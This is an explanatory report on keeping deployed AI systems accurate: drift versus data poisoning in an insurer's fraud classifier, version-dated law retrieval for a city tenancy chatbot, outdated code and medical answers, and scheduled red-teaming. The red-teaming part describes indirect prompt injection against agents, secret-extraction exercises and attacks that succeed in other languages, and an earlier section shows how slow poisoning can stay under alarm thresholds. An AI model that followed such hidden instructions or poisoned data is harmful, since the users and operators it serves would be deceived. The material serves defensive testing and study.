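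*Episode- and Hospital-Level Modeling of Pan-Resistant Healthcare-Associated Infections* reports an AUROC of 0.924 on cases from 2020 to 2023 but only 0.586, little better than guessing, on cases from 2024. The share of infections that were resistant had halved, from 75.7% to 37.6%, yet only three of the model's inputs had a stability index above 0.20. Only 60 cases were from 2024, so the size of the fall in AUROC is uncertain, but chance is very unlikely to explain all of it.

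A model can also develop a serious fault while its AUROC stays stable, because AUROC doesn't measure calibration. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the cases to which it gives a 30% chance turn out to be positive. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* trained a model on emergency patients from 2016 and 2017 and ran it on those from 2018 to 2023. Its AUROC rose slightly, from 0.860 to an average of 0.875, but its average daily error in predicting how many beds the hospital would need rose from 0.04 to 7.42, mostly between 2020 and 2022.

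Monitoring the inputs may not reveal this fault either. *Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients* applied a model to 152 later patients and found no significant change in the model's six inputs or in how often patients were thirsty. The AUROC was still 0.88, but the predicted risks were too high on average and too extreme, with a calibration slope of 0.58, where 1 is ideal. With only 152 patients, though, the tests could have missed moderate changes in the inputs.

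Poor calibration is sometimes easy to correct. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, a study of Silesian intensive care patients from 2010 to 2020, separates level drift from structural drift. In level drift, all predicted risks are too high or too low, and the hospital only has to re-estimate the baseline risk. In structural drift, the importance of individual factors has changed, and the hospital needs a new model. Many individual factors had changed in the Silesian data, but the changes partly cancelled out, and the model as a whole showed only level drift.

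The insurer should expect something between these two fields. Most of its customers are not trying to beat the classifier, but fraud rings are. The insurer investigates every claim that scores above 0.5, so it needs to check calibration as well as ranking. If all the scores drift downwards, fewer frauds score above 0.5, even if the classifier still ranks frauds above honest claims.

### Telling drift from an attack

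NSA and its partners offer a rule of thumb that gradual change suggests drift and abrupt change suggests an attack, but they give no data on how often it works. The rule fails when a new law changes the data abruptly or an attacker poisons it slowly. Slow poisoning can also stay far below the usual alarm thresholds. If a fraud ring and cooperating garages raise the share of claims containing "courtesy wash included" from 0.1% to 0.5% over a year, the stability index for that phrase reaches only 0.006.

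The rule can mislead even if the agencies are right about how attacks and drift usually look, because attacks are rare. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 changes the insurer detects are attacks, and 80% of attacks are abrupt, compared with 20% of innocent changes.

| | Attacks | Innocent changes | Share that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt | 40 | 190 | 17% |
| Gradual | 10 | 760 | 1.3% |

The speed of a change helps in deciding what to check first, since an abrupt change is 13 times as likely to be an attack as a gradual one. But five out of six abrupt changes are not attacks, and an insurer that never checked gradual changes would miss a fifth of the attacks. The real share missed is probably higher, because attackers who know the rule will slow down.

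The insurer can learn more about the cause by checking where the change occurred and who gains from it. A change of units affects every record from one feed, by the same factor and from the same moment. A new law takes effect on a published date and affects all customers it covers. An attack is more likely to be concentrated in a few garages, policies or staff accounts, and to lead to payments that the insurer would otherwise have refused. These patterns are not proof, since an attacker can wait for a new law and hide among the changes it causes.

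The insurer should also check whether the claims or the classifier changed. If the number of flags falls just after a monthly retraining, the insurer can run the previous month's classifier on the same new claims. If the old classifier flags as many as usual, the retraining caused the drop, and the insurer should look for poisoned examples or mistakes in the latest training data. If both versions flag fewer claims, the claims have changed, either through drift or because fraudsters have learned to evade both versions.

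The city can separate these causes by giving the chatbot the same questions every week, with the same reference documents. Different answers then suggest that the vendor has changed the model, which is not drift. Guan and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model, chose a different answer 25.5% of the time when researchers repeated radiology exam questions several months later. Language models often give different answers to the same question, so the city should ask each question several times to learn how much variation is normal.

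If nobody can explain a change, the insurer should treat it as a possible attack and keep the affected claims out of the training data until someone can. If the cause was drift, waiting a month makes the classifier somewhat less accurate, but training on poisoned claims could teach it to let the ring's frauds through.

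## Finding answers made wrong by changes in law or technology

When a tenancy law changes, tenants keep asking the chatbot the same questions and it keeps giving the same answers, even if they are now wrong. Monitoring inputs and outputs cannot detect this problem, called concept drift. The city can't rely on complaints either, since tenants often have no way of knowing that an answer is outdated.

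But the city can find out in advance when the right answer will change, because legislatures set and publish the date. Germany, for example, relaxed several tenancy rules on 1 January 2025. Its parliament, the Bundestag, had passed the act on 26 September 2024, according to the Bundesrat's *Viertes Bürokratieentlastungsgesetz* (2024). Anyone running a German tenancy chatbot had about three months to prepare.

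### Old law on new facts, new law on old facts

One of the relaxed rules concerns tenants who object to a termination because moving out would cause them hardship. They used to need a signed letter, but since 1 January 2025 they can object in "text form", which includes email, according to the legal publisher Haufe.

Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, turned this change into a test question. A landlord gives notice on 10 February 2025, and the tenant objects by email on 20 February. The landlord rejects the objection because it has no handwritten signature. The objection is valid, but a model that learned the law before 2025 may say that it isn't. Prior and colleagues call this error, in which a model applies repealed law to new facts, post-cutoff staleness. (A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contain little or nothing.)

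The opposite error is to apply new law to old facts, which the paper calls recency bias. If the tenant had sent the email on 20 December 2024, the objection would have been invalid, and a model that applied only the current rule would wrongly treat it as valid.

The benchmark's answer relies on the version of the rule in force when the tenant objected. By that reasoning, the new rule also covers a tenant who received notice in December 2024 and objected by email in January 2025. It doesn't cover an objection emailed in December 2024, even if the tenant asks the chatbot about it in 2026. The chatbot therefore needs the date of the objection, which may differ from the dates of the notice and the question.

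### How five models did on German statutes

Prior and colleagues had a Google model write 697 questions and answers from successive versions of provisions in six German statutes. Two senior law students and a qualified lawyer checked them and accepted 312. The rejected questions included those with the same answer under both versions, so a model that applies the wrong version should usually answer the remaining questions incorrectly.

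The 312 questions fall into three groups. For 115 of them, the law changed after 1 November 2024, which was after the knowledge cutoff of the two models tested on them. Another 113 describe older facts, and answering them requires an earlier version of one provision. The last 84 require several provisions, at least one of them in an earlier version. The researchers tested three newer models on the second and third groups.

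They compared four ways of supplying the law:

- **None.** The model relies on what it learned in training.
- **Web search.** The ChatGPT and Claude models decide for themselves whether to search and what to search for. DeepSeek has no search tool of its own, so a separate program gives it search results.
- **Dated retrieval by similarity.** A program finds the date in the question, discards every version that was not in force then, and supplies the provisions that most resemble the question.
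- **Dated retrieval from the table of contents.** The program applies the same date filter, but the model picks provisions from the statute's table of contents.

Another Google model graded each answer from 0 to 1 on its outcome, its reasoning, the provisions it cited and the version it applied. A legal expert independently graded 192 of the answers, and the expert's scores differed from the model's by 0.12 on average. The table shows how often the outcome received full marks.

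| Questions | Model | No law supplied | Web search | Dated, by similarity | Dated, from contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New law | ChatGPT-5.1 | 40% | 47% | 83% | 83% |
| New law | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24% | 63% | 87% | 83% |
| Old law, one provision | ChatGPT-5.2 | 50% | 47% | 73% | 73% |
| Old law, one provision | Claude Opus 4.5 | 35% | 64% | 79% | 81% |
| Old law, one provision | DeepSeek v3.2 | 37% | 40% | 50% | 44% |
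| Old law, several provisions | ChatGPT-5.2 | 43% | 39% | 57% | 62% |
| Old law, several provisions | Claude Opus 4.5 | 26% | 64% | 74% | 79% |
| Old law, several provisions | DeepSeek v3.2 | 27% | 30% | 39% | 45% |

Both kinds of dated retrieval beat web search for nearly every model and group, and the two performed about equally well. DeepSeek benefited least from them.

The outcome scores make the models look better than they are, because many of the questions have only two possible answers. The reasoning also matters, since a tenant may have to argue the case with a landlord. On the new-law questions, ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right outcome 40% of the time without being given the law, but it applied the right version of the law in only 14% of its answers and never got full marks for its reasoning. With dated retrieval, it applied the right version in about three quarters of its answers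 and got full marks for its reasoning in almost half.

The models were instructed to refuse to answer when they had too little information. With no law supplied, ChatGPT-5.1 never refused a new-law question, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 refused 22 of the 115. Refusals lower the scores in the table, although refusing is safer than giving a wrong answer. Leaving out Claude Opus 4.5's 25 refusals raises its score on single old provisions from 35% to about 45%.

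### Two studies of Chinese law

*LexKairos* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on nine tasks in Chinese law, separating two skills that the German questions combine. In one task, the models received a statute's name and a date and had to name the version in force on that date. The best score was 61%. In another, they received a particular version and a date and had to say whether that version was in force. The best models got 93% right, though guessing would get about half.

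Letting GPT-5.4 reason at length before answering raised its score on the second task from 67% to 91%, but its score on the first stayed at about 60%. Models can evidently compare dates once they have them, but don't reliably recall which versions existed. In 85% of the mistakes on the first task, on average, the model named the right statute but got the version label wrong or left it out. The task requires the exact label, so a model that failed it might still be able to state what the provision said.

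In *Can LLMs Time Travel?*, Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked models to recite provisions as they stood in particular years. The models did best on versions from 2021 and 2022, near their training cutoffs, and worse on earlier and later ones. This pattern could produce both errors that Prior and colleagues describe. The German evidence for recency bias is weaker, and Prior and colleagues themselves call it mixed.

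Fan and colleagues then built a search agent, a model that plans and runs its own searches. It can search the web and a store of 16 statutes, which holds every historical version of each statute with the dates it was in force. One inheritance dispute from 2001 to 2004 was about whether a recorded will could override a notarised one. It could not under the law of the time, but the Civil Code of 2021 changed the order of priority. The agent retrieved the old law and answered correctly, while the systems without a date filter applied the current code and got the opposite result.

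The agent scored 96.7 out of 100 for reciting provisions, compared with 63.3 for the best model without the store. But on the other six tasks it averaged 49.1, compared with 48.4 for DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model that used no search. These results clearly show that the store helps a model quote the right text, but the German results are better evidence that it also helps a model reach the right conclusion.

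### Why web search alone was unreliable

Web search raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on single old provisions from 35% to 64%, but slightly lowered ChatGPT-5.2's. Errors can occur at each step of a search.

The model first has to run a search, and it may not if it has high confidence in a repealed rule. The search then has to target the right period. Fan and colleagues counted the searches that mentioned a date on two sets of test questions, where 527 and 571 of the questions named a year. Existing search agents made between 97 and 227 such searches, while the agent trained on dated questions made 502 and 537. All of these agents used a model with 7 billion parameters, so larger commercial models may do better.

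Fan and colleagues found that web search results often cut provisions short and mix them with commentary. Newer pages also tend to rank higher. Prior and colleagues cite an experiment in which models ranked passages higher when researchers changed only the passages' publication dates to later ones. In their own tests, web search scored 0.20 to 0.24 points lower (out of 1) on facts from before 30 October 2014 than on later ones. They found no such significant difference in the other three settings.

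A preference for new pages may have helped Claude Sonnet 3.7 on questions where the law had just changed, but ChatGPT-5.1 gained only seven points from web search on those questions. A newly amended rule may have few pages about it, while years of articles on the old rule are still online.

Unlike the web, the statute stores contain only legal texts, and the program filters them by date. When Prior and colleagues removed the date filter for some of the questions, accuracy dropped substantially, although they don't say by how much. A chatbot that searches both current and repealed statutes therefore needs a date filter.

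The test was easy for their filter, however, because the questions included a date that it could find with a simple text pattern. Real tenants often leave out the date or mention several.

### A register of rules for the chatbot

The city can build the same protection in five steps.

A housing officer goes through the chatbot's 400 test questions and the most common enquiries, and lists the provisions each answer depends on.

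Each entry in the register gives the provision, each version's start and end dates, the official source and the event that decides which version to use. For the German rule on objections, that event is the tenant's objection. *Die Einführung des Textformerfordernisses in der Gewerberaummiete* (Arnold, 2024) gives the other details this entry needs: the act dates from 23 October 2024, appeared in the federal law gazette as number 323 of 2024, and took effect on 1 January 2025.

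In a paper published by the German tenants' association, Weidt (2025) lists three tenancy changes made that day. A register could record them like this.

| Rule | Until 31 December 2024 | From 1 January 2025 | What the operator has to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objecting to a termination because of hardship | Signed letter | Text form, such as email | Answer and legal basis |
| Form of long commercial leases | Written form | Text form | Answer and legal basis |
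| Tenant's right to inspect the landlord's billing records | Derived from a general provision | Set out in tenancy law | Legal basis only |

Someone with legal training has to check each entry for transition rules, because the date of the facts doesn't always determine which version of the law applies. The act's text in the Bundesgesetzblatt (2024), the federal law gazette, includes such a rule for business records. Under that rule, a document's retention period determines whether the new version covers it.

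The register also needs a routine for finding changes that nobody has entered. The city already compares the statutes in the chatbot's store with the government's official edition. It could repeat this every week and flag any statute whose hash no longer matches, since that statute has probably been amended. Many of the mismatches will be editorial corrections, which were a common reason for rejecting questions in the German study. The comparison also misses court rulings, which can change how a provision applies without changing its text.

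**The city should write test questions for both sides of each date.** One question dates the tenant's email 31 December 2024, and its twin dates it 1 January 2025. The city should count the pairs in which both answers are correct, because a chatbot that always applies current law gets half of the individual questions right. If the chatbot answers 48 of 60 questions correctly, it may have got as few as 18 of the 30 pairs right, or as many as 24.

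A third question should leave out the date, and the correct response is to ask for it. A fourth should test a related rule that has not changed. According to Haufe, a tenant whose notice mentioned the right to object must object at least two months before the notice period ends. A chatbot that has learned that an email is enough should still warn a tenant who is about to miss this deadline.

**Retrieve by date.** When a statute changes, the housing office keeps the old version and gives it an end date. For each enquiry, the program then selects the version for which

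valid from ≤ date of the deciding event < valid to.

The office can add a new version of a law, with its future start date, as soon as the legislature passes it. A tenant who asks in November about an email to be sent in January then gets the right answer.

The chatbot should decline to answer when it lacks the version of the law that a question depends on. Old versions can be hard to get. Prior and colleagues found no official, machine-readable German database of past versions, so they used a privately run website. If the city's archive begins in 2015, the chatbot can't safely answer a question about 2012.

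The program should make this decision before it calls the model, because models differ widely in how they follow an instruction to refuse. With dated retrieval, ChatGPT-5.2 refused 11 or 15 of the 113 questions about single old provisions, depending on the method, and Claude Opus 4.5 refused none or one. If no version matches the date, the program can tell the tenant so and give the housing office's telephone number. The tester should include a few questions from before the archive begins to check that this works.

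A newer model from the vendor might know the latest rules without any of this, but the next amendment would make it outdated too.

### Code that calls withdrawn functions

Software goes out of date in a similar way. Programmers rely on libraries, collections of ready-made functions that other people maintain. When the maintainers replace a function, they usually mark the old one as deprecated, meaning that programmers should stop using it. The maintainers may later remove it. For example, PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, replaced torch.svd with torch.linalg.svd. A model trained on years of old code may still use torch.svd.

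*What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that 37.4% of the library calls written by GPT-3.5, now a very old model, were deprecated. The public code that models learn from is slow to change. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (2025) cites a study in which programmers eventually replaced only 22% of deprecated calls.

Newer models do better but still have the problem. In *LibEvoBench*, Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 29 versions of three Python libraries. GPT-5.5 scored 92.3 out of 100 on functions that had stayed the same and 86.1 on functions that had changed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 89.3 and 82.4. Describing the required function without naming it raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points. Telling the models which version the project used brought no further gain.

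This matches the German results, in which models without the legal text applied the wrong version even though the questions gave the date. A date or version number helps when a program uses it to select the right text, but it does little for a model that has not learned how the versions differ.

Cipollone and colleagues tested the models without tools. They argue that tools often wouldn't help, because a model with no information that a function has changed won't look it up. It tends to use a familiar function that still runs, so automatic checks may not detect a problem.

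Even models that are given the new information don't always use it properly. Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, gave 11 models a description of each of 270 library changes and asked for example code. About 75% of the examples used the changed function as described, at least in part, and 42.55% of those ran, so only about a third of all the examples both used the change and worked. With full documentation, the share that ran rose to 66.36%. Asking the models to check their own code, or to reason before writing it, also helped. The models were mostly small or old, so current ones would probably do better.

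Liu and colleagues tried to make three small models forget deprecated functions, between 76 and 81 per model, through further training. Functions deprecated after a model's training cutoff were much harder to remove than those deprecated before it, probably because the model had seen the old function many times and its replacement rarely or never. Further training is therefore least effective for the newest changes, and current documentation is the better remedy for those.

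For code, the right answer depends on the installed software version rather than the date of the facts. Many projects deliberately stay on old versions, so the newest function can be as wrong for them as a withdrawn one is for others. Le-Anh, Hai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Repository Boundaries*, built a test for this by running code for 316 tasks under both older and newer library versions. The insurer's engineers can test code from an AI assistant in a similar way, by running it under the exact versions that the monthly training program uses and treating every deprecation warning as a failure. They can run it again before they upgrade a library.

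### Medical answers that follow superseded evidence

Systematic reviews can show roughly when a medical answer changed, though there is no official date. These studies collect all the good evidence on one question, and the Cochrane organisation updates many of its reviews when new evidence appears. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) turned 16,501 Cochrane reviews into questions with three possible verdicts: supported, refuted or not enough information.

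Cochrane had reviewed 1,535 of the questions more than once, and the verdict had changed for 512 of them. In 2011, for example, there was not enough evidence to say whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children. By 2019, a review had concluded that they may, though the benefit may be small and the drugs increase the risk of resistant bacteria. The 512 questions form the MedChangeQA dataset.

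Eight models gave the outdated verdict on between 32% and 41% of these questions. Choosing among the three verdicts at random would give the outdated one about 33% of the time, so these figures alone are weak evidence that the models had memorised old reviews. Six of the eight matched the old verdicts better than the new ones, but some differences were tiny.

The results by year are more convincing. Average scores were lower for every year after 2016 than for any earlier year, although the models' training data ran to 2023. Vladika and colleagues also searched the training data of OLMo 2, one of the few models with public training data, and found that older reviews generally appeared more often than newer ones. Websites and later studies have had more time to repeat the older reviews. A model can therefore give an outdated answer even when its training data include the new evidence.

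A hospital could keep a register of the reviews and guidelines its system depends on, with the date of each update. It would have to check for updates regularly, since nobody announces a new medical finding months in advance.

### Labels and reference answers that expire

Because 512 of the 1,535 verdicts changed, a test built from the original answers would now contain many wrong ones. Cochrane reviewed all of these questions again, perhaps because new evidence had appeared, so the share of verdicts that changed is probably lower for medical questions in general.

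Prior and colleagues describe two legal datasets with the same problem. GerLayQA contains about 21,000 questions from a German legal forum, with lawyers' answers. Its developers removed questions about statutes that had since changed. This kept the remaining answers correct but removed the questions that would have exposed an outdated model. LEXam has 4,886 law exam questions from 2016 to 2023, and its developers acknowledge that some of the answers may no longer be right.

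The city should give every answer in its test key a start date, an end date and a link to the register. When a rule changes, the program can then list the affected questions at once. Old answers to questions about a specific date remain correct and should stay in the test.

The insurer has to do the same for its training labels. In the earlier example, a new law required it to pay claims from drivers who had hidden their delivery work. The insurer trains on the latest 12 months of claims. Two months after the law changed, such claims are still labelled fraudulent in 10 of those 12 months, so the retrained classifier gives a new claim of this kind a fraud score of about 0.83. If such claims arrive at a steady rate, the score falls to 0.5, the level above which the insurer investigates, six months after the change. If investigators need two months to close each case, it reaches that level after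 eight months.

The insurer can avoid this delay by changing the old labels in its training copy to match the new law. It should leave the original records as they are, because those decisions were right when it made them. It can find the affected claims only if it recorded why it called each one fraudulent. If a driver hid the delivery work and also staged the collision, the claim should keep its fraud label, because staging a collision is still fraud.

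## Red-teaming publicly accessible systems on a schedule

The city can use the register of rules to identify which questions to test when the law changes, but not to predict what strangers will type into a public website. It can find that out in advance through red-teaming, which is authorised testing where people or programs try, as an adversary would, to make a system fail.

Anyone with a browser can use the city's chatbot and keep asking until something works, whereas the insurer's fraudsters need a policy before they can file a claim. The city doesn't know who the chatbot's users are, how well they read English or whether they are asking in good faith. When one of them gets a scandalous answer, a screenshot can reach thousands of people within hours, and some of those people will try the same question.

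### New York's business chatbot

In October 2023, New York City launched a chatbot to answer business owners' questions about the city's rules. It ran on Microsoft's AI service, and the city promised "trusted information" from more than 2,000 of its web pages. Five months later, two newsrooms published articles about the answers it had given their reporters. The Markup's *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (2024) quotes a housing policy expert who called the worst answers "dangerously inaccurate".

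The chatbot told reporters that businesses could take a cut of workers' tips and refuse cash, and that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. All of this is illegal in New York, except that landlords can refuse vouchers in rare cases. The chatbot also could not correctly state the minimum wage. The reporters needed no special skill to find these faults. They asked plain questions that any shopkeeper or landlord might ask.

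The answers also varied. One reporter got the right answer about vouchers, but ten colleagues who asked the same question all got the wrong one. An official who tested the question once and happened to get the right answer would have missed the problem.

The city left the chatbot online. According to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024), Mayor Eric Adams promised to fix it, and the city added a warning not to use its answers as legal or professional advice. When a reporter asked the chatbot whether its answers were suitable for professional business advice, it answered yes. Readers soon found more wrong answers about work and housing.

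The city later improved some answers and seemed to narrow which questions the chatbot would answer. In January 2026, the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and put its cost at about half a million dollars. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the city had taken it down by 4 February, 22 months after the first story. Mamdani presented the decision as a budget saving, but his spokesperson said a member of his transition team had got the idea from the newsrooms' reporting.

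Anyone with a list of common questions and a lawyer to check the answers could have found these faults in an afternoon. Any testing the city did before launch either missed them or didn't stop the release.

### What a clean test shows

Suppose testers make n independent attempts to make a chatbot fail, and every attempt has the same chance p of success. The chance that none succeeds is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. For 300 attempts without a success, it is

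1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%.

A quick approximation is 3/n. If one of the 300 attempts succeeds, the bound rises to about 1.6%.

A 1% rate may sound low, but a determined user won't stop after one attempt. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, so at a true rate of 1%, someone who tries 100 times succeeds with probability

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

| True success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
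|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |

A test of 300 attempts with no failures can't rule out the bottom row. To be 95% confident that someone who tries 100 times has at most a 5% chance of succeeding at least once, the city would need about 5,840 attempts with no failures.

These attempts also have to be independent. If testers ask 30 questions ten times each and the chatbot gives the same answer every time, they have made only 30 useful attempts, and the upper bound is nearly 10%. Repeats are still useful when a system's answers vary, but they only show how reliably it handles those 30 questions.

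Real attackers do better than the formula suggests when they start from attacks that have worked elsewhere. In March and April 2025, the company Gray Swan AI ran a month-long public competition in which almost 2,000 people attacked AI agents built on 22 models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was among the sponsors. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that the organisers then replayed a selection of the successful attacks on 19 models. One attack per forbidden behaviour produced between 20% and 60% of the 44 behaviours. With ten attacks each, the figure approached 100% for most models.

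An average rate can also hide large differences between tasks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later competition on the same platform. Participants hid instructions in documents, web pages or code that an agent would read, and tried to make it do something harmful without telling its user. The attacks' success rate ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All the successful attacks on Opus 4.5 came in 13 of the 37 scenarios, so the rate was zero in the other 24 and well above 0.5% in some of the 13. The city should count failures separately for each harm it cares about.

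### Why testers' attempts are not a sample of users' attempts

A chatbot's failure rate in testing can differ from its rate in public use. If testers succeed in 3 of 300 attempts and the chatbot receives 2,000 questions a day, the number of failures could be much lower than 20 a day, because testers choose attempts they expect to work, while most tenants ask routine questions, such as when they will get their deposit back. The number could also be higher, because routine questions can cause failures too, as they did with New York's chatbot, and because tenants ask about situations that no tester thought of, in spelling and slang that no tester used.

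Dziemian and colleagues give several reasons not to read their success rates as real-world frequencies. Participants chose which models and scenarios to attack, and a few skilled people produced a large share of the successes. Participants could also reuse attacks that had worked on another model. They saw the whole conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause, which real attackers rarely do. Dziemian and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, although the chance of success over many attempts can be much higher.

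The success rate also depends on what the organisers count. Participants in that competition made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 of them for a verdict, and succeeded 8,648 times. That is 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of those submitted. In the 2025 competition, about 62,000 of 1.8 million attempts succeeded, or 3.4%, but the paper reports an average of 12.7% because it divides by user sessions instead.

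A housing officer's grades for a random sample of real answers are a better guide than the red team's success rate to how often ordinary users get a bad answer. The success rate is useful for comparing two versions of the chatbot when the same people attack both under the same rules. The city should report the two measures separately.

### From a list of harms to a fixed set of past failures

Before testing starts, the city writes down the harms it wants to prevent. Its list might include telling a tenant to leave a home they could keep, telling a landlord that an illegal fee is allowed, revealing another person's enquiry, and giving advice on subjects outside tenancy law. The last is easy to overlook. GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026) describes a Thai bank's chatbot meant only to explain staff benefits. When testers asked it in Thai about the stock market, it named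 particular securities in a way readers could take as investment guidance.

The next step is a written agreement on scope and permission. It names the copy of the system to test, the accounts, dates and methods that testers may use, and the person to call if something goes wrong. The vendor must also agree, because the testers will be attacking its model. In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) ran an exercise in which more than 80 invited experts tried to extract secrets from simulated chatbots and other applications. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) says that the rules limited the use of AI tools and banned participants from trying to overload the systems, working together or sharing answers.

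The city needs both inside and outside testers. Housing officers know the law and the chatbot's weak points, but they tend to phrase questions the way their office does. An adviser from a tenants' group, a hired security tester and speakers of the city's main languages will phrase them differently. Whoever built the chatbot can explain to the testers how it works but shouldn't judge the results.

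Testers and judges also have to agree beforehand on what counts as a failure. IMDA's 2026 exercise simplified this by hiding a unique code in each application, so judges only had to check whether a participant had the code. Dziemian and colleagues used a program to check whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and in most scenarios also had a language model judge whether its final answer concealed the action. In the 2025 competition, automated judges decided first, and participants could appeal to human experts. AISI coordinated the judging with NIST's US AI Safety Institute. Staff of the US institute's successor at NIST, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, co-wrote the later paper.

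Wrong or biased advice is harder to define. In late 2024, IMDA asked experts from nine countries to look for cultural stereotypes in four language models. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) states that the experts submitted 2,209 answers as failures and that trained reviewers accepted 1,335 of them, or 60%. Some questions forced the model to choose between two groups, and it may have picked one only because it was named first. The city could have a lawyer review each submitted answer without knowing which tester submitted it, and count the answer as a failure only if the lawyer agrees that it would mislead a tenant.

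Testers then record every attempt, including those that fail, with the exact wording, the language, the date, the chatbot's version and its full answer. Without a record of the failed attempts, nobody can calculate a success rate or tell whether the next round was as thorough.

After each round, the city looks for the cause of each failure and corrects it, rather than blocking the tester's exact words. If the chatbot's answer allowed an illegal fee because the reference store lacked the rule, adding the rule also corrects the answers to other wordings of the question. A warning on the web page, such as New York's, doesn't correct any answers.

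The city adds every failure to a permanent set of tests that it reruns in each later round. One clean repeat is weak evidence of a fix, because a question that produced a bad answer 20% of the time has an 80% chance of passing once even if nobody has fixed anything. It would pass 14 repeats in a row only about 4% of the time. When Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of successful attacks, many failed on the same model where they had worked before.

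The fixed set can't replace new attempts, for the same reason the insurer's tester has to start fresh after each improvement. The city's log might look like this after three rounds.

| Round | Earlier failures that occur again | New attempts that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| January | none to repeat | 6 of 300 |
| April, after fixes | 0 of 6 | 5 of 300 |
| July, with a new model | 2 of 11 | 9 of 300 |

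In the April round, all six fixes held, but the chatbot was hardly any safer against new attempts. In July, the new model brought back two old faults.

Even a perfect score on the fixed set can mislead after the model changes. Dziemian and colleagues found that the 44 attacks in their set that had beaten Opus 4.5, the most robust model, worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Opus 4.5. If the city built its set from a weak model's failures and then rents a stronger model, the new model may pass every test and still have weaknesses of its own.

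The set should stay private, or it will end up in training data like other public test questions. The organisers of both competitions withheld most of the successful attacks, partly for this reason and partly to prevent misuse.

### When to test again

A schedule ensures that testing happens even when nobody thinks anything has changed. Suppose a fault appears at a random moment, affects one in 1,000 of the chatbot's 2,000 daily questions, and lasts until the next round finds it. With quarterly rounds, the fault lasts about 45 days on average and gives about 90 tenants a bad answer. Monthly rounds would reduce this to about 30 tenants but cost three times as much. Dziemian and colleagues also plan quarterly competitions with new scenarios and current models, because published attacks on old models quickly lose their value.

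Most faults appear when somebody changes the system or when the world around it changes, so the city should test after certain events as well as on a schedule. If it controls the timing of a change, it should also test before release.

| Event | What to test |
|---|---|
| The vendor supplies a new model | The whole fixed set and a full round of new attempts in every language |
| The chatbot gets a new tool, such as access to tenants' records | New harms that the tool makes possible, on an isolated copy with invented records |
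| The housing office adds a new source of documents | Questions on the subjects it covers, and whether a false document changes the answers |
| A new tenancy law has a start date | Pairs of dated questions, before the law takes effect |
| Somebody reports a serious failure | The reported question at least 14 times, and related questions the same day |

The city should also run the new-model tests if its weekly questions suggest that the vendor has changed the model without announcing it.

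Publicity is a good reason to test quickly. In New York, readers began trying their own questions as soon as the first story appeared. If a city tests only the question that was reported, newspapers will probably report related ones the next day.

### Experts, public exercises, automated tests and rewards

The two Singapore exercises of 2024 and the two Gray Swan competitions give some idea of what different designs produce.

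| Exercise | Testers | Length | Attempts or reports | Accepted failures | Prize money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, in person, 2024 | 54 experts | Half a day | 2,209 reports | 1,335 | not stated |
| Singapore, online, 2024 | 308 | 12 days | 3,104 reports | 1,887 | not stated |
| Gray Swan, 2025 | almost 2,000 | One month | about 1.8 million attempts | over 62,000 | $171,800 |
| Gray Swan, reported in 2026 | 464 | Three weeks | 271,588 attempts | 8,648 | $40,000 |

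The experts in Singapore's exercise each found about 25 accepted failures in half a day, while the online participants each found about six over 12 days. The experts had attended workshops on the subject first, and the online participants could come and go, so skill alone doesn't explain the difference. IMDA had told its experts to write as ordinary users rather than attackers, and 86% of their accepted failures needed only one question.

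The two competitions paid about $2.80 and $4.60 in prize money per success. These figures understate the cost of public exercises because they exclude building the scenarios, running the models and judging the results. Many successes also repeat the same discovery. One participant in the later competition wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

In Singapore's January 2026 exercise, each member of a small multilingual group had three hours to attack seven simulated applications in English and the same seven in a regional language. Everyone extracted at least one secret in each language, though only six people solved everything. IMDA sorted the attacks into four broad types, of which two worked clearly more often in the regional languages, one worked about equally often, and one worked more often in English. In one case from IMDA's *Singapore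 AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), a participant needed more than an hour and 58 techniques to get a secret out of an application in English, but only one simple question in Khmer. All the applications ran on two fairly small open models, so the exact rates may not apply to a large commercial one. Even so, if the city's chatbot passes a test in English, the city still knows little about what it will tell tenants in other languages.

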